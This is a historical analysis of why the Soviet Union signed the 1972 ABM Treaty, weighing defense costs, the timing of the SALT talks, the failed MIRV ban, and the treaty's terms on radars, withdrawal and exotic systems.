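The CIA revised its estimate of Soviet defense spending four years after the treaty, but Soviet leaders didn't need that estimate to know what they were spending. They may not have known what defense cost the country, because planners, not markets, set Soviet prices. A radar's price in rubles didn't show what else the factory could have made with the same engineers and materials. The CIA makes this point in *Many Burdens of Defense*, where it calls its own ruble estimates "a very uncertain measure of burden."

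Secrecy made it even harder to compare one use of resources with another. Soviet officials may have had a clearer idea of what an American missile defense would cost than of the true cost of their own. Foster had given Dobrynin a figure over lunch, and American magazines published Sentinel's expected cost in 1967.

A large Soviet missile defense would have caused noticeable shortages of electronics. The CIA estimated that in 1970 the Soviet armed forces took about 90 percent of the country's integrated circuits, 60 percent of its electronics and half of its communications equipment. A large missile defense would have needed a great deal of all three. Few integrated circuits could be diverted from civilian use, so unless production grew, new ABM radars and computers would have competed for them with missiles, aircraft and other weapons.

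Competition for electronics may have mattered more to Soviet leaders than the effect on living standards. Ustinov and the missile builders had good reason to resist a defensive program that would compete with theirs. No record shows Ustinov making this argument, but it would help explain why a government that spent so freely on weapons was willing to give up this one.

The CIA wrote in 1975 that it had little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders saw the burden of defense. Politburo members rarely discussed it in public. When they did, they said the money could be better used elsewhere but the country would pay for defense as long as necessary. They could have said this to any audience, and it reveals very little about missile defense.

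Nazarkin is more direct, although he was writing about the years around 1990. He recalled that American negotiators tried to interest the Soviet Union in building its own missile-defense shield, which he saw as an attempt to push it into "an economically ruinous race." He added that, from the Soviet point of view, the race was useless for security. Soviet finances were much worse by then, so his economic objection may not have applied in 1972, though his security objection could have.

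### Could the Soviet Union have paid?

In the 1960s, some American military officers thought the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race McNamara predicted. The National Academies account reports that supporters of an American defense made this argument and also claimed that the United States could stay ahead if it moved first.

The CIA disagreed in 1966, writing that there was "no question" that the Soviet Union could spend tens of billions of dollars more on missile defense. It described the Soviet economy as "perennially stretched tight" and expected another round of the arms race to delay improvements in living standards and sharpen disputes among the leaders. But it thought an economic breakdown was unlikely. It also said Soviet leaders might decide a nationwide defense was too costly.

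Soviet spending after the treaty supports the CIA's view that the country could pay for a defensive race. In *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects*, the CIA estimated that defense spending grew by 4 to 5 percent a year in constant prices, from 35–40 billion rubles in 1967 to 53–58 billion in 1977. That increase was several times Kitchen's estimate of the annual cost of a nationwide missile defense. Although economic growth was slowing, the government still found money for new ICBMs with MIRVs.

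The Soviet Union also kept paying for air defense, and by the 1980s it had more than 10,000 anti-aircraft missiles. Participants in the 1979 symposium claimed that it had outspent the United States by five to one on missile-defense research since the treaty, although many of them wanted a larger American budget.

Soviet spending on air defense counts against the view that Soviet leaders rejected missile defense because it was poor value. McNamara wrote in 1966 that the Soviet Union had spent substantially more on air defense than the United States for over a decade and had wasted most of the money. The US Strategic Air Command believed that about 85 percent of its bombers would get through. A government that accepted such poor returns on air defense might also have accepted a missile defense that stopped only a few warheads.

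Soviet air defense differed from missile defense, though, because it already existed and had factory managers and officers to argue for it. Bombers were large and slow, and the United States could not add them as cheaply as it could add warheads with MIRVs. Most importantly, no treaty on offer would have removed the American bombers or limited American air defenses in return for Soviet restraint. With a treaty on missile defense, Soviet leaders could save money and stop the American program at the same time.

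The Soviet Union had already scaled back its plans before 1972. In late 1966 American intelligence could see seven ABM sites around Moscow, though work on one had stopped. Each site, with 16 launchers, apparently corresponded to two Soviet complexes. The Soviet Union eventually completed the equivalent of four sites. We would expect such a cutback if the cost had begun to worry Soviet leaders, but the A-35's weakness against MIRVs was another good reason to stop.

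In 1975, the CIA concluded that cost did not seem to have weighed heavily in Soviet military decisions. At the time, it thought that defense took less than 8 percent of Soviet GNP. The CIA raised its estimate a year later, which strengthens the conclusion, because Soviet leaders had kept buying weapons that cost much more than the agency had thought.

A nationwide defense would have required a painful but manageable increase in spending, and Soviet leaders accepted larger increases for other weapons. The figures therefore do not support the claim that the Soviet Union signed because it could not afford one. It is much more plausible that Soviet leaders chose not to pay for a defense that American MIRVs could defeat for a fraction of the price, especially when the same electronics could go into missiles that would reach their targets.

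## Whether Soviet policy moved when the American program moved

If Soviet leaders agreed to limit missile defenses because they feared the American program, their interest in limits should have grown when that program advanced and faded when Congress threatened to cancel it. Enough dated records survive from both sides to check this.

| Date | American program | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | Nike-X is in development, with no decision to deploy it | Moscow opposes the idea of doing without ABM systems |
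| February to June 1967 | Johnson holds back the money for Nike-X | Kosygin defends ABM systems and wants any talks to cover offensive weapons too |
| September 1967 | McNamara announces Sentinel | Moscow still sets no date for talks |
| June 1968 | The Senate votes to keep paying for Sentinel | Moscow agrees to talks |
| February 1969 | Nixon halts Sentinel for a review | Soviet leaders ask for limits on offensive and defensive weapons |
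| August 1969 | Safeguard survives in the Senate by one vote | Moscow agrees in October to open the talks |
| April 1970 | The United States offers to let each side defend only its capital | The Soviet delegation accepts the principle |
| December 1970 | Congress is paying only for sites that protect silos | Moscow proposes a treaty on ABM systems alone |
| May 1971 | Nixon is asking Congress for a fourth site | Moscow accepts a freeze on offensive missiles alongside the treaty |
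| May 1972 | No site is working yet | Moscow signs |

### Kosygin defends missile defense

When Foster suggested to Dobrynin in January 1964 that both countries do without large ABM systems, the Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow. Nazarkin recalls that the Soviet government opposed the idea. The United States had not decided to deploy anything, so there was no American defense for the Soviets to fear. Their opposition fits the fear explanation, but a government that believed in its own interceptors would also have opposed the idea.

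Johnson tried again three years later. On 21 January 1967 he wrote to Kosygin to propose talks that would "curb the strategic arms race." On 27 February Kosygin replied that his government was "prepared to continue the exchange of views," according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these letters.

Earlier in February, Kosygin had discussed missile defense in London with British Prime Minister Harold Wilson and Foreign Secretary George Brown. The British let an American official take notes from their record of the conversation, and his notes are in the National Security Archive's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967).

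Brown asked for a mutual understanding to halt ABM systems before things went too far. Kosygin said that the Soviet Union had not made a final decision. He was scathing about the argument that missiles were cheaper than defenses, which he attributed to Johnson and McNamara, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way." He said that mankind could live in peace if all countries could perfect their missile defenses.

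But Kosygin also said he fully understood the view that one side's defenses push the other to develop new offensive weapons. He called ABM systems very costly and said he did not want to develop them. He expected that if both countries gave up ABM systems, the money would go into offensive weapons. He added that the United States was doing less work on missile defense than the Soviet Union was.

These remarks count against the idea that Americans eventually persuaded Moscow by explaining how defenses drive an arms race. Kosygin already understood that argument in February 1967 and drew a different conclusion from it. He also didn't sound afraid of American defenses, but he was talking to a close American ally and was unlikely to admit it. His comparison covered only the amount of work each country was doing, not its quality.

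American officials suspected that the Soviet program was in trouble. In March 1967 they told their NATO allies that Galosh was a rough counterpart of Spartan but less advanced. According to the *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), they inferred from the irregular pace of construction that Soviet engineers might have made a false start, run into technical difficulties and gone back to research. If they were right, Kosygin may have had no final decision to report because he was waiting for his engineers. But this was a guess, and it isn't evidence of what anyone in Moscow thought of American radars.

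Kosygin made much the same argument at Glassboro in June. *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, Read's State Department summary of the meeting, reports that he blamed world tension on the growth of offensive weapons "beyond reason," not on ABM systems. He asked what mankind could gain from an agreement that stopped ABM systems but let other weapons development continue. He said he would agree with McNamara if the two countries considered "the entire complex of the arms race in offensive and defensive weapons." McNamara replied that he had meant both kinds, and Johnson repeated this in the afternoon. Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper.

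Two days later Johnson told Kosygin that he had held off authorizing full development of an American ABM system so that the two countries could explore an agreement. He asked several times when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that the war in Vietnam and the situation in the Middle East had to come first.

Johnson was more or less warning that the United States would deploy a defense unless Moscow agreed to talk. A government that already feared American missile defense would have had good reason to set a date for talks, but Kosygin didn't. He may not have believed the warning, or his colleagues may have disagreed about how to respond.

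Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought Soviet officials were divided. On 4 August 1967 he wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk about a recent lunch with Dobrynin. Dobrynin had said that it was hard for a diplomat to argue this subject because opponents of an agreement could produce technical arguments he couldn't dispute. Thompson was sure that Dobrynin meant the military, and concluded that the Soviet government had been debating the problem at length.

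Thompson wrote this six weeks before McNamara announced Sentinel. If he understood Dobrynin correctly, some Soviet officials already wanted an agreement before the United States had decided to build any missile defense. Dobrynin also told him that the large audience at Glassboro had inhibited McNamara, who had made a much more convincing case in private. So Dobrynin, a senior Soviet diplomat, either found the American argument persuasive or wanted Thompson to think he did.

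### The Senate vote of June 1968

Soviet policy did not change quickly after McNamara announced Sentinel. Moscow set no date for talks for nine months, probably in part because of the Vietnam War. State Department historians write that Khrushchev's successors reacted with hostility to the American escalation and nearly froze relations for much of the two years after 1965.

On 24 June 1968 the Senate defeated an attempt to cut off funds for deploying Sentinel. Three days later Foreign Minister Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. Supporters of missile defense later cited the timing as evidence that Moscow negotiates when the United States builds.

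However, Moscow had signaled before the senators voted that it was ready for talks. Johnson had written to Kosygin on 2 May, proposing that they announce talks during the United Nations debate on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 21 June Kosygin replied that the Soviets attached "great importance" to restraining the arms race and hoped that "before long it will be possible more concretely to exchange views." The next day Johnson suggested announcing the talks on 1 July, when the treaty would open for signature, and Kosygin accepted on 27 June. These dates come from the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange.

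Kosygin's first reply was vague, and he accepted a definite date only after the Senate vote, so the vote might have hurried his acceptance. But Johnson had proposed that date only five days earlier, and Moscow would have needed a few days to answer in any case.

The letters rule out the Senate vote as the cause of the Soviet change of policy, but Sentinel may still have mattered. The program had been official American policy since September 1967, and anyone in Moscow who followed American politics could have expected the Senate to support it. Other things had also changed since Glassboro. The United States and North Vietnam had begun peace talks in Paris in May 1968, which weakened the objection Kosygin had raised with Johnson, and the Soviet Union had been adding ICBMs quickly.

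MIRVs can't explain the timing either. The United States first flew Minuteman III and Poseidon, the missiles it had designed to carry MIRVs, on 16 August 1968, seven weeks after Moscow had agreed to talks. The flights didn't deter Soviet leaders. About two days later, with the Politburo's approval, Kosygin proposed opening the talks in Geneva on 30 September and announcing them on 22 August (Kosygin, 1968, *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*). He wanted the talks to cover offensive missiles and missile defenses together, as he had at Glassboro. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August, and Johnson called off the announcement.

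### Safeguard and the opening of the talks

Soviet leaders raised the subject again within weeks of Nixon's inauguration. Tigay quotes a note that Dobrynin gave Nixon on 14 February 1969, in which they called for "the limitation and subsequent reduction of strategic arms, both offensive and defensive." They insisted that an agreement must not weaken either side's security.

Nixon had just halted Sentinel for a review and had not yet announced Safeguard. If the Soviets wanted to limit missile defenses because they feared the American program, their interest should have been lower at this point, but the note shows no sign of that. This is only modest evidence against the fear explanation, because Nixon had not canceled the program and Soviet leaders may have wanted an agreement before he decided to go ahead.

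The rest of the year fits the fear explanation better. In June the Nixon administration told Moscow that it was ready to begin talks, but Moscow did not agree to a date until October, two months after Agnew's vote saved Safeguard. If the Senate had canceled the program, Soviet leaders would have had less reason to hurry. But Moscow also had a separate reason to improve relations with the United States, because Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border in 1969. Dobrynin, in memoirs that Tigay summarizes, described a "sharp aggravation" in relations with China at this time and wrote that Moscow saw friendship between Washington and Beijing as a threat.

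At the first round of SALT, in Helsinki, neither delegation committed to a position. In January 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a report on what the Soviet delegates had said about missile defense. According to Burr's summary, they had expressed concern about Safeguard, and their chief negotiator, Deputy Foreign Minister Vladimir Semenov, worried that ABM systems were destabilizing.

Semenov's complaint is some of the best evidence that the American program bothered Moscow. But he was objecting that defenses would upset the nuclear balance, and he could have said the same about an American system no better than the Soviet one. His complaint was also a clear change from Kosygin's position in London and at Glassboro. In under three years, Soviet officials went from defending ABM systems as humane to calling them dangerous.

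Kissinger told Nixon that Moscow most likely wanted a limited system to protect it against attacks from other countries. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on." China was the obvious example. During the talks, both governments assured each other that their defenses were for use against Chinese missiles. These assurances were convenient because both wanted an agreement, but they may also have been partly true. In 1967 Thompson had told Dobrynin that their two countries were in the same position with respect to China, and Dobrynin had agreed.

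### Defending only the capitals

In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side defend only its capital, and the Soviet delegation showed interest immediately. Laird and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Kissinger's staff, doubted that interest because they thought the Soviet answer was somewhat equivocal. They also worried that the answer would leak, because Congress would be even less willing to pay for Safeguard if it learned that Moscow would accept a very small defense. The news eventually leaked, and in August the Soviet delegation strongly reaffirmed its position.

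A Soviet leader would have accepted the offer whether he feared Safeguard or thought all large defenses were a waste. The Soviet Union could keep the only defense it was building, while the United States would have to give up its silo sites and ask Congress for money to defend Washington.

In the same month, the CIA tried to explain why the Soviet Union had significantly cut back its plans for the defense of Moscow. Its analysts thought Soviet leaders had probably recognized that an attacker could defeat the system by sending more warheads than it could handle at once or by exhausting its interceptors. They inferred this from what they could see of the construction, and the declassified memorandum is heavily censored. The memorandum supports the claim that Moscow had lost confidence in the A-35 against a large American attack, but it does not suggest that anyone there thought Safeguard would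 do better against a Soviet one.

In August the United States also offered to ban ABM systems altogether, hoping to make a broad agreement more attractive. The Soviet delegation still preferred to let each side defend its capital. A ban would have left Moscow open to a Chinese attack, and Soviet officers and factory managers had already put years of work into the A-35. Neither fear of losing a race nor a belief that all defenses are dangerous explains why the Soviets wanted to keep Moscow's 64 interceptors, since a ban would have removed every American one too.

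### A treaty on missile defense alone

The talks stalled in the autumn of 1970. The Soviet delegation wanted any broad agreement to count American nuclear weapons based in Europe, and the Americans refused. In December Moscow formally proposed that the two countries first agree on ABM systems and leave offensive missiles for later. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, the Soviets had wanted such an agreement for some time because it would let them keep modernizing their missiles.

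At Glassboro in 1967, Kosygin refused to discuss missile defenses unless the talks also covered offensive missiles. Three and a half years later, his government reversed that position and wanted to discuss defenses alone.

Kissinger may have encouraged the change when he secretly told Dobrynin early in 1970 that the United States might consider a limited agreement. Some American officials also favored reaching an agreement on ABM systems first, because they thought neither side would need more missiles once it knew that the other's defenses would stay small.

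Moscow made its proposal when political support for American missile defense was weak. In January 1971 Sonnenfeldt and his colleague Wayne Smith warned Kissinger that Congress was "highly unlikely" to pay for a defense of the population and might cancel Safeguard entirely. They cited an estimate that, against the worst attack the United States expected in 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defense.

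Soviet diplomats could see much of the political trouble and, according to Tigay, reported to Moscow on the divisions in Washington. Dobrynin later complained that Congress, the Pentagon and members of the administration contradicted one another. If the Soviet government had only wanted to stop Safeguard, it could have waited to see whether Congress would do so without Soviet concessions, but it pressed for a treaty. It may have doubted that Congress would end the program, since the Senate had so far kept it alive. Or it may have been more interested in stopping whatever the Americans might build after Safeguard.

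In March 1971 Nixon wanted the American delegation to propose that the United States defend missiles at four sites while the Soviet Union kept its one site at Moscow. He knew his negotiators thought the proposal was hopeless, but he hoped Soviet leaders would worry that he planned to expand Safeguard into a nationwide defense.

If the Soviets were worried, their negotiators showed little sign of it. Burr describes the meeting on 26 March at which J. Graham Parsons, the State Department's representative, tried to defend the American proposal. Petr Pleshakov, the deputy minister for radio technology, led the Soviet side with "sharp but good-natured questions." The Soviets thought the proposal was absurd and asked why the Americans would not keep to their own idea of defending the capitals.

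Kalashnikov remembered a man complaining about Soviet early-warning radar, and that man was presumably Pleshakov. Pleshakov was at the negotiations in March 1971, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that he made the complaint before the treaty. If he did, the Soviet negotiator who most enjoyed picking apart the American plan was privately worried about Soviet radar.

### The compromise of May 1971

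Kissinger had meanwhile been negotiating secretly with Dobrynin. In early 1971 Kissinger told him that the United States would like to conclude an ABM agreement within 18 months. Dobrynin replied that limits on defenses would also help curb the race in offensive arms. Kosygin had told the British in 1967 that he understood this argument, but he had kept defending ABM systems.

By 28 January Kissinger and Dobrynin were discussing a separate ABM treaty together with a freeze on offensive missiles, but they had not settled which to negotiate first. In early May Semenov suggested to Gerard Smith in Vienna that the treaty come first and the freeze afterwards, although Dobrynin had already accepted negotiations on both at once. Kissinger was furious that the delegations might take credit for a breakthrough he wanted for the White House. He telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May, accused Moscow of bad faith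 and used the quarrel to press for a quick settlement.

Nixon announced the result on 20 May. The Soviet Union had given up its demand that an ABM treaty come first. It had also stopped insisting that the treaty limit each country to defending its capital, which left room for the silo sites the Americans wanted.

These concessions are good evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to limit American defenses enough to give something up in return, as we would expect if they feared losing a missile-defense race. But they gave up fairly little. The freeze let the Soviet Union keep the missiles it already had and finish those it was building, and Kissinger had casually agreed to leave out submarine missiles, which he later had to reverse. A government that simply wanted its missiles to be able to reach their targets would also have thought these were good terms.

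The two sides spent the next year arguing about how many sites each could have.

| Date | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| March 1971 | Four sites for the United States, one for the Soviet Union | Capitals only |
| July 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or three silo sites | Capitals only |
| September 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or two silo sites | One capital site and one silo site for each |
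| May 1972 (agreed) | One capital site and one silo site for each | One capital site and one silo site for each |

The American proposals of July and September 1971 gave both countries the same choice, but everyone knew that Moscow would choose its capital and the United States would choose the extra sites. In September Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that he wanted an ABM agreement "only on the basis of the principle of complete equivalence." In August Kissinger had privately admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation, that he had "no military rationale" for the extra sites. He held on to them because the administration had already asked Congress to fund them and because they put pressure on the Soviets.

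The Soviet delegation proposed an explicit ban on defending the whole national territory, and the Americans readily accepted. If Moscow worried that Safeguard might grow into a nationwide defense, the ban was an obvious way to prevent that, but a government that thought such defenses were destabilizing would have proposed it too. A government planning to build its own nationwide defense would have been unlikely to propose the ban, which makes it harder to argue that Moscow was only playing for time.

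### Why the talks produced no ban on MIRVs

If the fear explanation is right, American MIRVs made a defensive race unwinnable for the Soviet Union, and Moscow should have wanted to ban them. It had the chance in the spring of 1970, when the United States had tested MIRVs but not yet deployed them. Both delegations proposed a ban, but their proposals differed on almost every important point.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
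|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the other side's territory | Required | Not allowed |

Without inspectors, the United States had no good way to check the ban on production in the Soviet proposal, because satellites cannot show how many warheads a factory is making. Radars and other sensors can follow flight tests, but the proposal allowed those. The Soviet Union could have used the tests to catch up, and would then have been ready to deploy MIRVs if the agreement broke down.

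Garthoff explained the Soviet objection in an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH. The United States had already tested a MIRV successfully, and the Soviet Union had not begun testing. Under the American proposal, he said, the United States could legally have stockpiled "thousands and thousands of MIRVs", while the Soviet Union could not have run the tests it needed to develop one.

The American delegation asked Washington for permission to add a ban on production, which would have removed this objection, but the White House refused. Garthoff said that senior Soviet officials later told him their government would have accepted a ban on testing as part of such a deal, even though it would have left the United States with a tested MIRV and the Soviet Union without one. Kissinger believed that Soviet leaders were not ready for any ban. Garthoff did not question that Kissinger believed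 this, but pointed out that nobody had tried to find out whether he was right.

Garthoff had helped conduct the talks and was repeating private remarks made afterwards, when Soviet officials risked nothing by saying they would have agreed. Kissinger also had a reason to think a ban was impossible, because it excused his decision not to seek one. *Diverting the Arms Race*, Kienenger's paper on this dispute, describes a fight between supporters of a ban in the State Department and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. The failure to ban MIRVs therefore shows more about the American government than about the Soviet one, and it isn't strong evidence that MIRVs didn't worry Soviet leaders.

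Semenov's own speech is harder to reconcile with the fear explanation. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), an American paper on the talks from the National Security Archive, quotes his speech of 27 April 1970. He argued for a ban on producing multiple warheads and denied that they made deterrence more effective. He said people who thought they did reasoned as if missiles in fixed silos were the only weapons. He added that there were also submarines, and that with early-warning systems the silos "may be empty" by the time an enemy's warheads arrived.

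He was hinting that the Soviet Union might launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. If his government believed this would work, it had less reason to fear that American MIRVs would destroy its ability to retaliate. But he was a negotiator, and he would have called the other side's new weapon pointless whether or not it worried him. Kalashnikov's estimates of how few Soviet missiles would survive, if he had made them by then, suggest that the missile forces were much less confident.

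The terms Moscow asked for are more informative than the speech. It proposed a ban on producing and deploying MIRVs, which would have kept them off American missiles while letting Soviet engineers go on testing. That request makes sense for a country that is behind and expects to catch up. On missile defense, Moscow accepted very low limits on deployment for both countries, with no end date, and did not ask for time to catch up.

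The Soviet Union was behind in MIRVs and refused a freeze that would have kept it behind, but it accepted a freeze on missile defense. Being behind therefore can't have been enough to make it give up a race. Soviet leaders could reasonably expect to catch up in MIRVs because they had very large missiles to put them on. At least some American officials thought they could. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* of May 1972 warned that the Soviets "can catch up to us in MIRV," while the United States could not catch up with them in the number of missiles. Kienenger adds that Nixon and Kissinger underestimated how quickly the Soviets would catch up in MIRVs.

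Fear of losing the race could explain the difference in Moscow's behavior if Soviet leaders thought their lag in missile defense was permanent. The difference would also make sense if they thought MIRVs were worth having and large missile defenses weren't.

### Did Moscow wait for parity?

The sequence could also mean that Moscow refused to negotiate while it was behind in offensive missiles and agreed once it had caught up. Americans offered this explanation at the time. In *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, an ABC broadcast on 1 July 1968, the day Johnson announced the talks, Downs (1968) doubted that the Soviet general staff would have approved them without parity. Tigay, following the historian Ronald Powaski, says Moscow came to the talks from a position of strength. A Defense Department history says the arrival of parity was also why the Nixon administration took part.

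The missile counts fit the parity explanation, though not perfectly. From 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles and added no more. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union had about 1,000 ICBMs when SALT began and about 1,500 when it ended, and its submarine launchers quadrupled over the same period. Moscow agreed to talks in June 1968, well over a year before SALT opened, so it was still behind at that point, though Soviet leaders could see parity coming.

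The parity account explains why the Soviet Union changed its position on limiting offensive missiles much better than fear of American defenses does. In 1967, when the United States had far more missiles, Kosygin insisted that any talks cover offensive weapons. By December 1970 the Soviet Union had passed the United States in ICBMs and was still building more, and it wanted to leave offensive weapons out. Fear of American interceptors gave Moscow no reason to make that change.

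But parity doesn't explain why the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defense in particular. A government satisfied with its missile force could have stopped building missiles and kept working on interceptors. Moscow instead kept building missiles and agreed to limit interceptors, so Soviet leaders must have had a separate reason to think a missile-defense race was not worth pursuing.

Many of the steps toward the treaty are weak evidence of why the Soviet Union signed it. The agreement to talk in June 1968, the opening of SALT in November 1969 and the acceptance of capitals-only defenses in 1970 could each have come from fear of losing the race, from a belief that defenses were futile or destabilizing, or from a wish to protect the growing Soviet missile force.

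Soviet policy did not follow the American program very closely. Kosygin was unmoved when Johnson warned him in person that a deployment was coming, and his colleagues asked for limits in February 1969, when American construction had stopped. In May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty with a country that had no working defense and a Congress unlikely to pay for a large one. If Soviet leaders feared anything by then, it was probably the systems American engineers might build in the next ten or twenty years, rather than Safeguard.

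## What the treaty gave the side that was behind

If Soviet leaders worried about defenses that American engineers had yet to design, the treaty could serve as a hedge, limiting the Soviet Union's losses if the United States built them. In return, the Soviet Union gave up whatever defenses of its own the treaty prohibited. We would expect a treaty signed for this reason to restrict the technologies in which the United States was likely to pull ahead, and to let Soviet designers keep working.

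### What the treaty stopped

Article I of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972) bans a nationwide defense and also bars each country from providing "a base for such a defense." Without that phrase, a government could have spent years legally building the large radars for a nationwide system, then left the treaty and quickly added the interceptors.

Several other terms deal with radars. Article VI allows new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they are of little use for guiding interceptors in the interior. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the notes that accompany the treaty, limits most other phased-array radars to a "potential" of three million. A radar's potential is its average power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square meters, since more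 power and a larger antenna both help a radar find small objects far away. A radar with an antenna of 100 square meters would reach the limit at 30 kilowatts. The limit does not apply to radars for tracking satellites or checking compliance.

The radar rules probably constrained the Soviet Union more than the United States. In July 1970 the American delegation said that Soviet early-warning radars, which NATO called Hen House, already had significant ABM potential. It warned that it would regard any additional anti-aircraft missiles around them as inconsistent with an agreement. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig 2000), it was usually the Soviet Union that had to defend its compliance during the treaty's first fifteen years. The most serious American charge, in 1983, concerned the Krasnoyarsk radar, deep inside the country.

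Article VI also forbids both countries to give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, a summary printed with the treaty's text, reports some concern that such missiles and their radars might be upgraded to work against ICBMs. This was mainly an American worry, because the Soviet Union had a much larger air defense and the Americans had never been sure what the Tallinn line was for.

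Article V came closest to what a government afraid of American technology would have wanted. It forbade either country to develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. A space-based defense would have depended on light, reliable electronics and fast computers, which were American strengths. Because the ban covered development and testing, American engineers could not perfect such a system and have it ready to deploy later.

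The ban on mobile systems also affected Soviet designers. Since the early 1960s they had been working on a short-range system, the S-225, with radars that crews could move. The United States later cited these radars when it accused Moscow of violating the treaty, according to Podvig's article *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on Soviet documents.

The treaty also bans several ways of increasing the firepower of the 100 launchers allowed at a site. Launchers may not fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload rapidly, and an interceptor may not carry multiple independently guided warheads. Article IX forbids either country to deploy ABM systems abroad or transfer them to other governments.

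| Term | Country it probably restrained more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No space-based, sea-based or airborne systems | United States | It was ahead in electronics and computing |
| No interceptors with several warheads | United States | It was ahead in MIRVs |
| No ABM systems in other countries | United States | It had allies close to Soviet territory |
| No mobile systems on land | Soviet Union | It was designing a system with movable radars |
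| No anti-aircraft missiles that can stop ballistic missiles | Soviet Union | It had many more anti-aircraft missiles |
| No more than 100 launchers at a site | Soviet Union | It could build in larger numbers without asking Congress |

The treaty protected the Soviet Union against better American defenses and the United States against more numerous Soviet ones. The American *Special SALT BriefNotes* stressed the second benefit, arguing that without an agreement the Soviets "could have deployed a comprehensive system." Laird and Packard had made the same calculation. The treaty was a hedge for both countries, so the American gains don't show that Moscow did badly.

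### What the treaty left open

The treaty didn't ban research. Each country could also develop and test fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges, with up to fifteen launchers in total across its ranges. The American ranges were White Sands, in New Mexico, and Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific. The Soviet range was Sary Shagan.

We can infer little about Moscow's confidence in its own research from its acceptance of a treaty that left research unrestricted. A Soviet government worried about falling behind had reason to object, because unrestricted research favors the country with the better laboratories. But a ban would have been almost impossible to verify without the foreign inspectors Moscow refused to admit, since under Article XII each country checks compliance with its own satellites and other equipment.

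Some of the terms accommodated equipment each country already had or was building. At a silo site, the treaty allowed two large phased-array radars comparable to those the United States was then building, and eighteen smaller ones. Around a capital, it allowed radars in up to six complexes, each no more than three kilometers across, without limiting the radars' power. One of the accompanying notes let a country keep older radars already operating around its capital, in addition to the six complexes. Only the Soviet Union had such radars, so it could build better ones without dismantling the old ones.

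Article VII allowed both countries to modernize their systems, and the Soviet Union made much more use of it. The United States closed Grand Forks, while Soviet engineers spent years replacing the A-35 with the A-135. Podvig reports that builders finished the new system's main radar in October 1987 and the military accepted the system for experimental service in December 1989. The treaty let the Soviet Union, which was behind, improve its technology while the United States had no working defense.

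Even with better technology, Moscow was not safe from a large attack. Soviet plans called for the A-135 to stop up to 35 Pershing II missiles, medium-range American missiles based in Europe, but the United States had thousands of other warheads. If Soviet leaders had hoped to use the treaty to catch up and then race, they had a modern design to copy in the A-135, but they never started a nationwide deployment.

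### How a country could leave

Article XV lets either country withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing country has to say what the events are, but the other country has no right to reject the explanation.

The treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice, which is far too little time to design and build a missile defense. The withdrawal clause was therefore most dangerous to a country whose rival had done its research and was ready to deploy. The Soviet Union had reason to dislike the clause if it expected American research to go better than its own, and its negotiators did argue that the clause was unnecessary.

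The United States also tried to use the possibility of withdrawal to put pressure on the Soviet Union. On 9 May 1972 Gerard Smith told the Soviet delegation that failure to reach a more complete agreement on offensive arms within five years could jeopardize American supreme interests and give the United States a basis for leaving the treaty. The five years ended in 1977 without such an agreement. That autumn the two governments reviewed the treaty and agreed that it was working and needed no amendment.

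After Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, Moscow tried to limit the right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Nazarkin recalls that the Soviet Union offered to reduce its strategic offensive weapons if both countries promised not to withdraw for 15 to 20 years. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, it shortened the period to ten years. The United States offered five years and then another five, on condition that both sides had eliminated all their ballistic missiles by the end of the ten years. Moscow refused because it relied on ICBMs much more than the United States did.

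Nazarkin thinks the idea may have come from Soviet officers and industrial officials who believed ten years was enough to develop reliable ways through an American defense. If so, they wanted time to improve Soviet missiles, not to build a Soviet defense. But he was not directly involved in those talks and is guessing. Podvig suspects the Reykjavik proposal was propaganda that the Soviet military had not approved, because Moscow apparently lost interest when the Americans later took up the idea.

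The Soviet Union eventually settled for a warning when it signed the START treaty in 1991, stating that START could last only if both countries complied with the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 anyway, and Russia stayed in START. The ABM Treaty had given Moscow a hedge for thirty years, but Moscow could not make it permanent.

### The clause on "other physical principles"

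Powerful lasers might one day replace interceptor missiles. Agreed Statement D, one of the notes attached to the treaty, provides that if someone creates ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that can replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two countries will discuss specific limits and agree on them through the treaty's amendment procedure.

*Disarmament in History and at Present*, an essay published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow research organization, attributes Statement D to Soviet insistence. Soviet scientists were developing and testing a powerful fixed laser at Sary Shagan, and they hoped to use it instead of interceptors in an effective missile defense. The head of the project also had relatives at the top of the Soviet government. This account does not fit a Soviet government that expected to fall further behind, which should have wanted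 to shut out such systems completely.

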